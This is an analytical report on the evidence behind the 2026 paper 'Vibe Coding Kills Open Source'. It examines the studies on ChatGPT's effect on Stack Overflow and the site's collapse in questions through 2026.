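# The evidence on declining developer engagement in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

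## What the January 2026 paper claims and what data it cites

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, copy and change, usually without paying. Much of it comes as packages (also called libraries), which hold reusable code that developers can include in other programs. Commercial software relies heavily on packages. The Financial Times app depends on more than 2,000 of them, according to Learner's July 2026 article in the newspaper's magazine, *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*. A package needs a maintainer, often unpaid, who fixes faults, reviews other people's changes and publishes new releases.

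In January 2026, four economists argued in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that AI coding tools put this arrangement at risk (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026). Vibe coding means building software by telling an AI tool what one wants, with little or no manual coding. In their account, people who build this way still use open-source packages, perhaps more of them than before, but engage less with the projects behind them. They skip the documentation, ask no questions in public and report no bugs. Maintainers who depend on that engagement for money or reputation then have less reason to publish and maintain their code.

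"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" uses an economic model to predict that more vibe coding will lead to fewer and worse open-source packages, even though programmers get more done, if maintainers earn their return only through direct contact with users. Early press coverage left out this condition. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* presented the damage as under way and "happening faster than anyone predicted". The January paper's data concern an earlier step in the argument, the loss of engagement, meaning visible contact between users and a project. The paper contains no data showing that the supply of open-source software has fallen, and it cites GitHub figures according to which developers are uploading more and more code to public projects.

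### One package, added by hand and by an agent

Suppose a developer wants charts on a web page and does the work by hand. She searches npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and reads the documentation of two or three candidates. She installs one, and npm counts a download. Her first chart comes out blank. She finds no answer on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, so she posts a question tagged with the package's name. Someone replies that she has hit a bug. She reports it in the project's issue tracker, a public list of bugs and feature requests, on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code. If she can fix the bug herself, she sends a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainer accepts or rejects. The trade publication LeadDev describes much the same steps as the traditional loop: download, documentation, a problem, a public question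 and sometimes a fix.

A second developer wants the same charts and asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code by itself, to make them. The agent picks a package, installs it, writes the code, gets the blank chart and rewrites the code until a chart appears. The developer may never learn which package the agent used.

The first developer leaves visits to the documentation, a download, a tagged question, an issue and perhaps a pull request. The last three are public. The second leaves a download, though the agent may also have fetched some documentation pages instead of relying on its model's training. The developer's conversation with the agent about the blank chart is in a private log. "There is still human-interaction data being generated, but that's private now," the researcher Johannes Wachs told Learner.

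Real developers mostly fall between these two. Many people who install packages by hand never post a question or file an issue, and many who use an agent still read the documentation. Koren and colleagues cite *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found that experienced developers use agents as assistants and keep control of the design and the core of the code. Such a developer probably knows which packages she has installed and may well report a bug in one. How far engagement falls as agents spread therefore depends on how often people with and without agents read documentation, post questions and file issues, and the January paper has no data comparing the two groups.

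### How maintainers benefit from being seen

A maintainer who gives code away captures only a small part of the value it creates. In Koren and colleagues' account, that part comes mostly through visibility. Downloads, citations and GitHub stars (bookmarks that users give to projects they like) build a reputation, which can lead to a job. Companies that find a project through its documentation or community sometimes hire the maintainer as a consultant or pay for support. Some maintainers also sell extras, such as a hosted version or additional features for large firms. A user who reads the documentation, opens an issue or asks a public question helps the maintainer earn these returns by drawing attention to the project and showing demand for it.

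Learner, who wrote software before working in newsrooms, credits getting a job at the Financial Times to a free tool that traced the downstream paths of rivers. The tool became unexpectedly popular a few months before Learner's interview. In the same article, Koren said more generally that there may not be much money in open source, "but every developer wants their package to be popular".

The account is plausible and draws on older literature, chiefly Lerner and Tirole's *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), but the paper doesn't show how much of a typical maintainer's return comes from documentation visits, how much from stars and how much from a salary. The only figure in that part of the text is a market-research estimate that large enterprises made up more than 69 percent of the market for open-source services in 2022. Koren and colleagues use it to distinguish large firms,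 which buy through formal procurement, from small teams and individuals, who find projects through community channels. The loss of engagement should therefore hurt most where maintainers depend on the second group. Later in the paper they cite a 2024 survey that put organisations' contributions to open source at $7.7 billion a year, mostly in employees' working time. An employer that pays staff to maintain a package it needs has less reason to care how many other people read the documentation.

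Downloads fit the argument poorly because the paper lists them among the things that build a reputation, and an agent's installation adds to the count just as a person's does. A maintainer who cites a download count loses nothing when agents do the installing, at least until employers and sponsors stop taking the number seriously.

### The evidence on engagement

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" devotes three short paragraphs and a two-panel figure to the claim that developer engagement has fallen. Koren and colleagues rely on three outside sources. The first is an academic study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*. The second is *Stack Overflow Is Almost Dead* (2025), an article by Gergely Orosz in his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. The third is a January 2026 GitHub comment by Adam Wathan,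 who created Tailwind CSS, a popular free package for styling web pages, and whose company sells paid products around it. The figure charts Stack Overflow questions and Tailwind downloads.

| Subject | What the paper reports | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow after ChatGPT | Access to ChatGPT cut activity by about 25% within six months, relative to platforms whose users had limited access (del Rio-Chanona and colleagues) | Causal estimate |
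| Stack Overflow since then | Traffic kept falling sharply (Orosz); a chart shows the number of questions falling | Time series |
| Tailwind's use and its public questions | Weekly npm downloads rise while Stack Overflow questions with the Tailwind tag decline | Time series |
| Tailwind's documentation and income | Documentation traffic is down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue is down close to 80% (Wathan) | Company statement |

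Only the estimate in the first row is designed to separate the effect of AI from other changes at the time. However, it concerns ChatGPT in the six months after its release, when it was a chatbot in a browser window, rather than the vibe coding in the paper's title. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an October paper on the economics of coding agents, dates the arrival of those agents to February 2025. Someone who took a question to ChatGPT in early 2023 had quite possibly chosen the package herself and read its documentation first. The estimate is therefore good evidence that people stop asking questions in public once they can ask a chatbot, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a coding agent chooses the package.

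The two Tailwind lines move apart, as the paper's argument requires. But the falling line counts questions on Stack Overflow, and people were abandoning the site across all subjects. Some of the decline would have happened regardless of what Tailwind's users did, so the third row is not independent of the second. The chart also sets both series to 100 at their March 2025 average, which makes proportional changes easy to compare but doesn't show how many questions there were to begin with.

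Of these figures, only Wathan's cover documentation or money, and they are one founder's account of one company. The paper's engagement data consist of public questions and traffic on one website, plus documentation traffic for one project.

The abstract of "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" describes vibe coders building software "often without users directly reading documentation, reporting bugs, or otherwise engaging with maintainers". Koren and colleagues assume, perhaps correctly, that bug reports decline. The paper has no data series on issue trackers, no counts of bug reports or pull requests over time, and nothing on how often users write to maintainers. The closest evidence is a report from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, that 20 percent of the security reports he received in 2025 were worthless AI output. Koren and colleagues cite it to illustrate the spread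 of low-quality code, and if anything it describes a maintainer with too much contact.

The paper's introduction names Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), Cursor (a code editor with AI built in) and Lovable (a service that turns written descriptions into working applications) as examples of tools that make vibe coding possible. Koren and colleagues did not measure whether users of these tools open a project's documentation, know which packages they have installed or report faults.

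"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" concludes that the patterns "suggest that AI mediation can divert interaction" away from the places where projects earn money and find contributors. This claim is more cautious than the paper's title, and the four rows support it.

### The evidence on AI adoption

The paper has stronger evidence that AI-written code spread fast. Its main source is Daniotti, Wachs, Feng and Neffke (2025), *Who is using AI to code?* They trained a classifier to recognise Python code written with substantial AI help, then ran it over more than 30 million contributions to GitHub. They estimate that by the end of 2024, AI was generating roughly 29 to 30 percent of US contributors' Python functions. Adoption was associated with a 3.6 percent rise in a developer's quarterly contributions. Koren and colleagues also cite two company heads. Sundar Pichai said in October 2024 that AI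 generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed, and Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90 percent" of the code at Anthropic.

These figures measure who wrote the code, not how the developer came to use the packages it calls. A programmer who lets an AI tool complete a function may have picked every package in the project. Koren and colleagues later write that vibe coding went "from near-zero to majority usage within two years". Daniotti and colleagues' estimate of 29 percent does not support that, because it is not a majority and an AI-written function is not necessarily vibe coding. Amodei's percentages are high enough to be a majority, but they describe professional engineers at a company that makes the tool.

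The estimate for the end of 2024 also predates the spread of coding agents. Newer counts measure the traces that agents leave in public code. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports about 1,106,000 public files on GitHub named AGENTS.md and 872,000 named CLAUDE.md, which hold standing instructions for coding agents. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for configuration files, telltale commit messages (a commit is a saved change to the code), author names and known bot accounts. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in one snapshot, and no single detection method caught more than a fraction of the activity. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a January study of agent adoption on GitHub, also relies on files and commits. Such counts run low because developers can switch off the label that credits an agent or never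 write an instruction file. They show that agents are in wide use in 2026, but they do not provide a share of all code to compare with the 29 to 30 percent.

The number of new packages has gone up over the same period. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that after February 2025, growth in new packages reached 23 percent on PyPI, the Python registry, and 123 percent on crates.io, the Rust registry. It cautions that these figures don't show that agents caused the growth or that the extra packages are usable. The figures don't refute a long-run forecast, but they do mean that the predicted shrinkage had not yet reached these registries.

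### Versions of the paper

The first public version is an arXiv preprint with a title page dated 23 January 2026. In February, Koren and colleagues reissued the paper with the same abstract as Discussion Paper 21145 of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists based in Europe.

Learner reported in July that the researchers had run experiments with six coding models. Packages that the models recommended often gained large numbers of downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. The January text contains no such experiments. Learner describes them alongside a quotation from the paper's conclusion, which suggests they come from a revised version, but the article gives no version or date, and they could belong to a separate study. Such a result would address the largest gap in the January evidence by linking AI models' recommendations to outcomes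 at particular projects, where the original could only show two Tailwind trends side by side. How much of the gap it fills depends on which forms of engagement the researchers counted, which the article does not specify.

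## The study of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow

In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. The site had been shrinking since at least 2016, when it had roughly 110,000 posts a week, so part of the drop would have come without ChatGPT. The only causal estimate that "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" cites on engagement comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), which tried to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. The study describes the six-month drop as more than five years' worth of that decline, but at the rate it gives, about 7,000 weekly posts lost each year, the drop equals nearly three years' worth.

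### The data and the comparison sites

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted posts week by week, mostly from the public archive of Stack Exchange, the network of question sites that includes Stack Overflow. A post here means a question or an answer. The main analysis runs from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, with 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 after it. The late start leaves out the surge in posting during the first year of the pandemic and its reversal in 2021.

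The study compared Stack Overflow with four sites where the researchers expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two are mathematics sites on the same network: Mathematics, for university-level questions, and MathOverflow, for research-level ones. The free version of ChatGPT was a poor substitute for either because it was bad at mathematics at the time, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams. The other two, the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, cover programming but serve people in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. Users there could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from, but the extra step probably slowed adoption.

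Koren and colleagues call all four sites "counterfactual platforms with limited access". That description fits the Russian and Chinese sites, but users of the mathematics sites had ordinary access to ChatGPT, which couldn't do their mathematics.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change at the less affected sites from the change at the affected site. The numbers in this example are invented.

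| Invented figures | Posts a week before the chatbot | Posts a week after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming site | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Comparison site | 200 | 180 | 90% |

If the programming site had kept pace with the comparison site, it would have ended at 900 posts a week. It ended at 700, and the 22 percent shortfall is the method's estimate of the chatbot's effect.

This estimate is right only if the two sites would have moved in parallel without the chatbot. If the programming site had already been losing an extra 10 percent in every earlier period, it would have ended at 810 without the chatbot, and the chatbot's real effect would be about 14 percent. If instead the comparison site's users also took up the chatbot, and that alone explains its drop from 200 to 180, then neither site would have shrunk without the chatbot. The real effect would be the full 30 percent,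 which the method understates.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues applied the same idea to five sites and 74 weeks with a regression:

$$\log(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta \times \text{Treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

Here *p* is a site and *t* a week. α gives each site its own baseline, since Stack Overflow is far larger than the rest, and λ accounts for anything that affected all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday. "Treated" equals one for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release and zero otherwise, and ε is the leftover variation. The number of interest is β, which, with complete data, equals Stack Overflow's average change in log posts minus the average change across the other four sites, weighted equally regardless of size.

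### The estimate

The estimate of β is −0.163 on a log scale, with a standard error of 0.0584. This is equivalent to a fall of 15 percent, with a range of roughly 5 to 24 percent within two standard errors.

The 25 percent in the January paper comes from a second version of the regression, which estimates a separate effect for each week relative to the week before ChatGPT's release. These estimates show a steady decline that starts about eight weeks after the release and levels off at around 25 percent by the end of April 2023. The 15 percent figure is the average over six months in which people were gradually taking up ChatGPT, while 25 percent is the decline reached by the end of that period. Koren and colleagues' phrase "within six months" is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake 25 percent for the average.

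Both figures count questions and answers together. For questions alone, the average fall is 10 percent, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold because the same two-standard-error range runs from a fall of 20 percent to a rise of about 1 percent. The January paper's argument is about users who no longer ask questions, and its own charts count only questions, so this estimate matches its claim best, but it is smaller and less certain than the one the paper cites.

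The preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), gives slightly different figures. Its coefficient is −0.170, a fall of 15.6 percent, which the abstract rounds to 16. The three researchers started the data in January 2019, gave each site its own linear trend, and used a transformation that behaves much like a logarithm but can handle weeks with no posts. For the journal, they shortened the window, took plain logarithms and moved the site trends into a robustness check. The presentation changed more. Both versions report an average fall of about 15 percent and a fall of about 25 percent by the end of the study period, but the preprint's abstract gives a number only for the average and the published abstract only for the endpoint.

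del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also looked at individuals, using Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of 89,184 developers. Respondents who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to post on the site every week than otherwise similar respondents who did not. That is a small gap, and a correlation. It may also be too small, because Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels and people who had drifted away were less likely to answer.

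### Did the sites move in parallel before ChatGPT?

Posting on Stack Overflow fell by roughly a tenth each year between 2016 and 2022. The middle of the study's later period comes more than eight months after the middle of the earlier one. If the comparison sites had held steady in 2022, then even without ChatGPT this design would have shown a fall of about 7 percent, almost half of the 15 percent.

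The study addresses this concern reasonably well. Post counts at the five sites moved similarly through 2022, and the result holds when each site is given its own trend. The preprint's main estimate includes such trends and is nearly the same. The precision of the estimate is more doubtful. The standard errors allow for shocks that hit all the sites in the same month, but not for one site drifting on its own for several months, and with only one affected site there is little data for estimating such drift. The true range is probably wider than 5 to 24 percent.

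*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) shows how drift can be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT. The study compared six discussion forums on Reddit for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, with 90 hobby forums. After ChatGPT's release, the curiosity forums lost 18 percent of their posts relative to the hobby forums. Ibrahim and Zaki then reran the analysis for 66 earlier dates, treating each as if it were ChatGPT's launch. The average result was almost exactly the same, because the curiosity forums had been losing posts relative to the hobby forums at that rate for years.

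Ibrahim and Zaki argue that drift of this size could account for every published estimate, including the Stack Overflow one. That claim goes further than their data, which come only from Reddit. They also write that no earlier study used a same-period comparison group that AI could not easily replace. This seems unfair to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who chose the mathematics sites for that reason. Their better objection is that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites does not remove the effects of anything peculiar to Stack Overflow from the estimate. The natural test would be to repeat the analysis of Stack Overflow and its four comparison sites with a series of fake launch dates. The weekly effects before the release partly serve as such a test, but they cover 48 weeks in the published version and 100 in the preprint, compared with the nearly six years that Ibrahim and Zaki examined.

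### Did users of the comparison sites have ChatGPT too?

Some Russian and Chinese users certainly got around the restrictions on ChatGPT, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could not observe how many. They note that VPN use jumped in Italy when the authorities blocked ChatGPT in 2023. They report that their result holds when they drop the Russian and Chinese sites and compare Stack Overflow only with the mathematics sites.

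Such leakage lowers activity on the comparison sites as well as on Stack Overflow, which makes the estimate too small, as in the second invented case above. The researchers therefore call 25 percent a lower bound. That is correct if leakage is the main flaw, but if Stack Overflow was also declining for reasons that didn't affect the comparison sites, the estimate could be too large.

### Did Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers matter?

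Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned posts written with it. The ban could have lowered the number of posts directly, by removing machine-written answers, and indirectly, by making the site less useful. *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of the ban, found fewer questions, answers and first-time contributors afterwards. But a before-and-after comparison can hardly separate the ban's effect from ChatGPT's, because the two came days apart.

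*Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Wang and Zheng, 2024) provides better evidence because only some Stack Exchange forums adopted bans. Those forums ended up with fewer and worse questions and answers than Wang and Zheng's model predicted they would have had without a ban. They attribute this to the AI answers being partly replaced by even weaker human ones, which then discouraged people from asking questions.

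Stack Overflow's own ban may therefore account for some of the 15 percent, but probably not most of it, since the ban was in force almost from the start and the steady decline began about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The distinction matters for the January paper because its argument predicts that developers will stop posting when a chatbot answers their questions, not that they will leave because moderators made the site worse.

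Some users also posted ChatGPT-generated answers despite the ban, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Shan and Qiu (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution*, found that Stack Overflow users who took up ChatGPT posted more answers than before, and shorter ones. If ChatGPT wrote some of the remaining posts, human posting fell by more than the count shows.

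### Other causal studies

The closest parallel is *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024), which estimated the effect on visits as well as posts. For visits, they compared Stack Overflow's traffic with a combination of other popular websites' traffic, weighted to match Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT. After the release, Stack Overflow had about a million fewer visits a day than this combination. For questions, they compared each of the 50 most popular topics with the same months a year earlier. They found a marked decline, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put at roughly 20 percent within 15 weeks. The same comparison on Reddit's developer forums showed no decline.

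*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies several designs to Stack Overflow data and reports a larger estimate for questions, a fall of 14 percent. The team's 2023 conference version, *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*, put the average fall at 2.6 percent. Such a large difference between the same team's estimates for the same site is a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

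| Study | Compared with | What it counts | Estimated effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Four other question sites | Stack Overflow questions and answers | −15% on average, −25% by the end of April 2023 |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Four other question sites | Stack Overflow questions | −10% on average, not significant at the 5% level |
| Burtch and colleagues | A weighted mix of popular websites | Visits to Stack Overflow | −12% |
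| Burtch and colleagues | Same months a year earlier | Posts in Reddit developer forums | No detectable fall |
| Xue and colleagues | Other activity within Stack Overflow | Stack Overflow questions | −14% on average, −28% by May 2023 |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Hobby forums on Reddit | Posts in 26 Reddit advice forums | +5%, with any fall above 3.4% ruled out |

Three teams using different comparison groups all found a decline on Stack Overflow, which is more convincing than any one of their studies alone. Ibrahim and Zaki, however, studied 26 Reddit advice forums, including several about programming, and found no decline in posting. They also checked whether machine-written posts were hiding a decline, and found too few to hide even the smallest one that earlier work had reported for Reddit.

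Burtch and colleagues attribute the contrast to social ties, which are stronger in Reddit's developer forums than on a site built purely to exchange information. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's strict posting rules send people with borderline questions to a chatbot instead. Under either explanation, the effect depends on the forum, so Stack Overflow's experience is weaker evidence about open-source projects. A project's issue tracker has rules and deals in facts, like Stack Overflow, but the same people meet there repeatedly, as they do on Reddit. It is also the only one of these places where a user can get the maintainer to fix something.

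### Which posts disappeared

Posts tended to fall more for programming languages used in more GitHub projects (a correlation of −0.45). del Rio-Chanona and colleagues matched 69 Stack Overflow tags to languages on GitHub and estimated how the trend in each changed after ChatGPT's release. Python and JavaScript were among the hardest hit, while posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running computations on graphics chips, rose slightly but not significantly. This part of the study has no comparison sites, because other sites use different tags. Still, one would expect this pattern if people left because ChatGPT could answer their questions, since it was trained on more examples of the popular languages. A decline in the site's culture or moderation would not obviously affect those languages more.

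Posts fell least among people posting for the first time, by 8 percent. They fell by a little over 20 percent among users with between one and 100 earlier posts, and by about 15 percent among those with more than 100. Burtch and colleagues found instead that newer users were leaving, since the average age of the accounts asking questions rose. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Burtch and colleagues measured account age in days and looked only at questions, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted earlier posts and included answers. Someone who joined a month ago and has posted five times is new by account age but not by number of posts.

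Experienced and expert users cut back on answers more than on questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that answering brings less visibility when fewer developers are around to see it. This would be the same mechanism that "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" describes, on a different site.

Studies disagree about the quality of the posts that Stack Overflow lost after ChatGPT's release. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues scored each post by its upvotes minus downvotes after five weeks and found no fall in the share of bad questions, so ChatGPT was not replacing only the weak ones. Xue and colleagues, covering much the same months, found that simple and mid- to low-quality questions were the most likely to disappear and that the average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially. Votes are a crude measure, and later work that examined the text of the questions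 supports Xue and colleagues' findings. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) covers two years of posts, and its journal version reports that questions became longer and harder after ChatGPT.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the longest data series. The researchers had an AI model sort 54,600 Python questions from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from 33 percent before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. The decline in basic questions was concentrated in subjects that already had many posts, such as loops or Beautiful Soup, a package for extracting data from web pages.

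These are shares of a shrinking total, so they don't mean that people now ask more hard questions. If the total drops below about 28 percent of its old level, the number of advanced questions has fallen too. The mix still matters to maintainers, because a beginner's question about a popular package publicizes it but seldom reveals a fault, while a hard question is more likely to reveal one. On this evidence, chatbots reduced publicity proportionally more than they reduced useful feedback.

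### From chatbots to coding agents

All the estimates in the table cover the chatbot era, when developers still installed packages themselves and saw the error messages. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so it did not cover later releases. Evidence on coding agents has to come from the agent era, which began in 2025.

The move away from public questions very likely extends to agents, and may go further with them, since a developer who never sees the error has nothing to ask about. But the size of the effect does not carry over, because many people who adopted agents in 2025 had already replaced Stack Overflow with a chatbot, so agents could not reduce their posting much further. Any additional damage to engagement would have to appear elsewhere, in documentation visits, bug reports or developers' awareness of which packages they are using, none of which del Rio-Chanona and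 colleagues measured.

Researchers cannot simply rerun the study on recent data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their comparison in May 2023 because good models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. Han and colleagues use data that extend into the agent era, but they treat ChatGPT's release as the only turning point and do not separate the effect of agents. Ibrahim and Zaki found that posts in Reddit's advice forums rose by 24 percent relative to the hobby forums in a later period, January 2024 to November 2025. They do not attribute the rise to AI, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and changed its search results in the same period.

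Any user can answer questions on Stack Overflow, and many questions involve no maintainer. Burtch and colleagues found some of the largest falls in topics such as arrays and SQL, the standard language for querying databases, alongside packages such as pandas and Django. Asking a chatbot how to sort an array takes no engagement away from an open-source project. Research on the projects themselves started later. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing* was already in print when *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of how language models affect open-source developers, reported finding no earlier work on how generative AI affects knowledge sharing inside software development communities.

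## Stack Overflow's decline since 2023

Monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell 99.1 percent, from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to 969 in September 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports both figures in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, using a public query of the site's database. In July, Learner had reported a fall of more than 98.5 percent, from more than 100,000 questions a month just before ChatGPT to fewer than 1,500 in the latest month.

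Stack Overflow opened to the public in September 2008, and by January 2010 its users were asking about 45,000 questions a month. The busiest month was March 2014, with about 207,000 questions. The yearly totals below come from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which relies on a count from August 2026.

| Period | Questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
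| 2018 | 1,876,061 | 156,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,100 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,800 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the total shrank by about 8 percent a year. It then fell by 41 percent in 2023, 49 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025. The fall may have paused since the summer. Cornelißen gives 1,019 questions for August 2026, and October had 808 by the 24th, a pace of about 1,000 for the month.

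### How the count works

The query counts questions in the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public copy of the network's database, by month of posting. It includes questions closed to new answers but excludes deleted ones, so the count for a given month keeps changing as questions are deleted, even years later.

These late removals are large. In January 2025 a GitHub user, hopeseekr, published the same count in *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats*, and the monthly figures for 2024 add up to about 524,500. By August 2026 the total for 2024 was 24 percent lower, while the total for 2023 had barely changed. Stack Overflow automatically deletes many unanswered, little-viewed questions after about a year. That would explain the difference, because by January 2025 it had already deleted such questions from 2023 but not those from 2024.

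Year-on-year comparisons therefore understate the decline when they are made soon after the latest month ends. For example, hopeseekr calculated a 40 percent fall from December 2023 to December 2024, but the fall is 58 percent using the August 2026 figure for December 2024.

Deletions have also reduced the counts for older months. Stack Overflow (2017) reported more than 8,000 questions on a typical day in May 2017, while the questions that remain from that month average about 5,900 a day. But the questions from 2026 have not yet gone through the one-year purge, so the real fall since 2022 is probably a little steeper than 99.1 percent.

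Some revisions go the other way, and it is unclear why. The August count showed 1,076 questions for June 2026 and 1,442 for July, a rise of 34 percent. Cornelißen's October figures show 1,705 for June and 1,175 for July, a fall of 31 percent. Single-month counts are too unstable to support claims of a recovery or a new collapse, although these revisions are tiny compared with the 109,120 questions of November 2022.

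Counts for an incomplete month can also be misleading. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported in January that volume had fallen to about 300 questions a month. That figure probably covered only the first few days of January, since the full month's total was about 2,900.

Changes to the site also affect the series. By early 2025 Stack Overflow had added the Staging Ground, which filters out some weak questions before they appear. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg also warns that the moderators' strike in summer 2023 and later changes to the AI content policy are breaks in the series. The strike had no obvious effect on the number of questions, which fell from 66,566 in May 2023 to 60,302 in August.

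The Data Explorer can also include deleted questions in its counts. Bill Karwin, a long-standing user commenting on hopeseekr's page, included them and found 29,693 questions in February 2025, fewer than in any earlier month since 2010. So deletions distort the series, but they didn't cause the decline.

### Questions and visits

Koren and colleagues write that "overall Stack Overflow traffic has continued to decline sharply" and cite a 2025 article by Orosz. The evidence in that article is a graph of questions asked each month, shared by Marc Gravell, one of the site's ten biggest contributors. It shows monthly questions back at their 2009 level by May 2025. Orosz gives no figures for visits, which is what website traffic normally means.

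The difference matters because most people who use Stack Overflow never post. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder, argues in Coding Horror's *You Can't "Vibe Code" Love* that if the site works as intended, 98 percent of programmers should find what they need through a search engine and never ask a question in their careers. Someone who reads an old answer about a package still sees its name and perhaps a link to its documentation. If visits had stayed steady while questions disappeared, maintainers would have lost much less publicity than the question count suggests.

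Visits have almost certainly fallen too, but outsiders can't count them directly. When a 2023 blog post claimed that ChatGPT had halved the site's traffic, Orosz, in *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?*, had to check with the company. Burtch and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's early effect was to reduce visits by 12 percent. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reported that 64 percent of respondents visit less for simple questions and 16 percent visit more to check the sources of AI answers, but those shares don't measure how many visits the site has lost.

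The company said in a statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that predictions of its demise "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". This is a fair objection to using the number of questions to measure the archive's usefulness. But the archive's continued usefulness doesn't help maintainers much, because a developer who gets an old Stack Overflow answer through an AI model may never see the page or the discussion around it.

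### Fewer answers

Learner reports that the response rate on Stack Overflow, once around 80 percent, has halved. The article doesn't define the rate, and recent questions have had less time to attract answers, so the real drop may be smaller. If the rate was still 80 percent in late 2022, the number of questions that got a response fell from about 87,000 a month to fewer than 400.

Stack Overflow questions were already getting fewer answers before ChatGPT. The blogger jpluimers (2026), in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*, charted questions and answers, including deleted posts, and found more than one answer per question until about 2018 and fewer than one from 2020. Karwin recalls that at the site's peak there were 100 to 200 new questions a day for every person who regularly answered.

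A low response rate further discourages people from asking questions, which leaves experts with fewer interesting ones to answer and another reason to leave. The number of questions can then keep falling even if AI tools stop improving, so some of the recent decline could be a delayed effect of the first users leaving.

### Why the 25 percent estimate can't cover the later fall

The study's 25 percent estimate applies to the end of April 2023. The table shows how many questions there would have been in September 2026 under different assumptions, starting from the 109,120 asked in November 2022.

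| Assumption | Questions in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The earlier decline of 8 percent a year continues | 80,000 |
| The same, with a single loss of 25 percent | 60,000 |
| The same, with a new loss of 25 percent every six months | 8,800 |
| Actual count | 969 |

The effect assumed in the third row is far larger than the one the study found, yet the predicted number of questions is still nine times the actual number. The monthly count halved almost seven times. The old trend and the 25 percent effect each account for a little less than half of one halving, which leaves about six halvings unexplained.

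AI may well have caused most of Stack Overflow's decline after April 2023, since the tools have improved a great deal and many more developers have taken them up. But nobody has estimated this later effect using a comparison group.

### Other explanations

People disagree about when Stack Overflow's earlier decline started. The Pragmatic Engineer says it began in 2014 and sped up in June 2020. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, which uses question counts from the site's official data interface, dates the sustained decline to March 2018. The drop after June 2020 was partly the end of a surge during the first lockdowns, when developers working from home could no longer ask a colleague at the next desk.

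Whenever the decline began, it sped up after ChatGPT's release. The number of monthly questions took more than eight and a half years to fall 47 percent from its peak, then halved in the ten months to September 2023.

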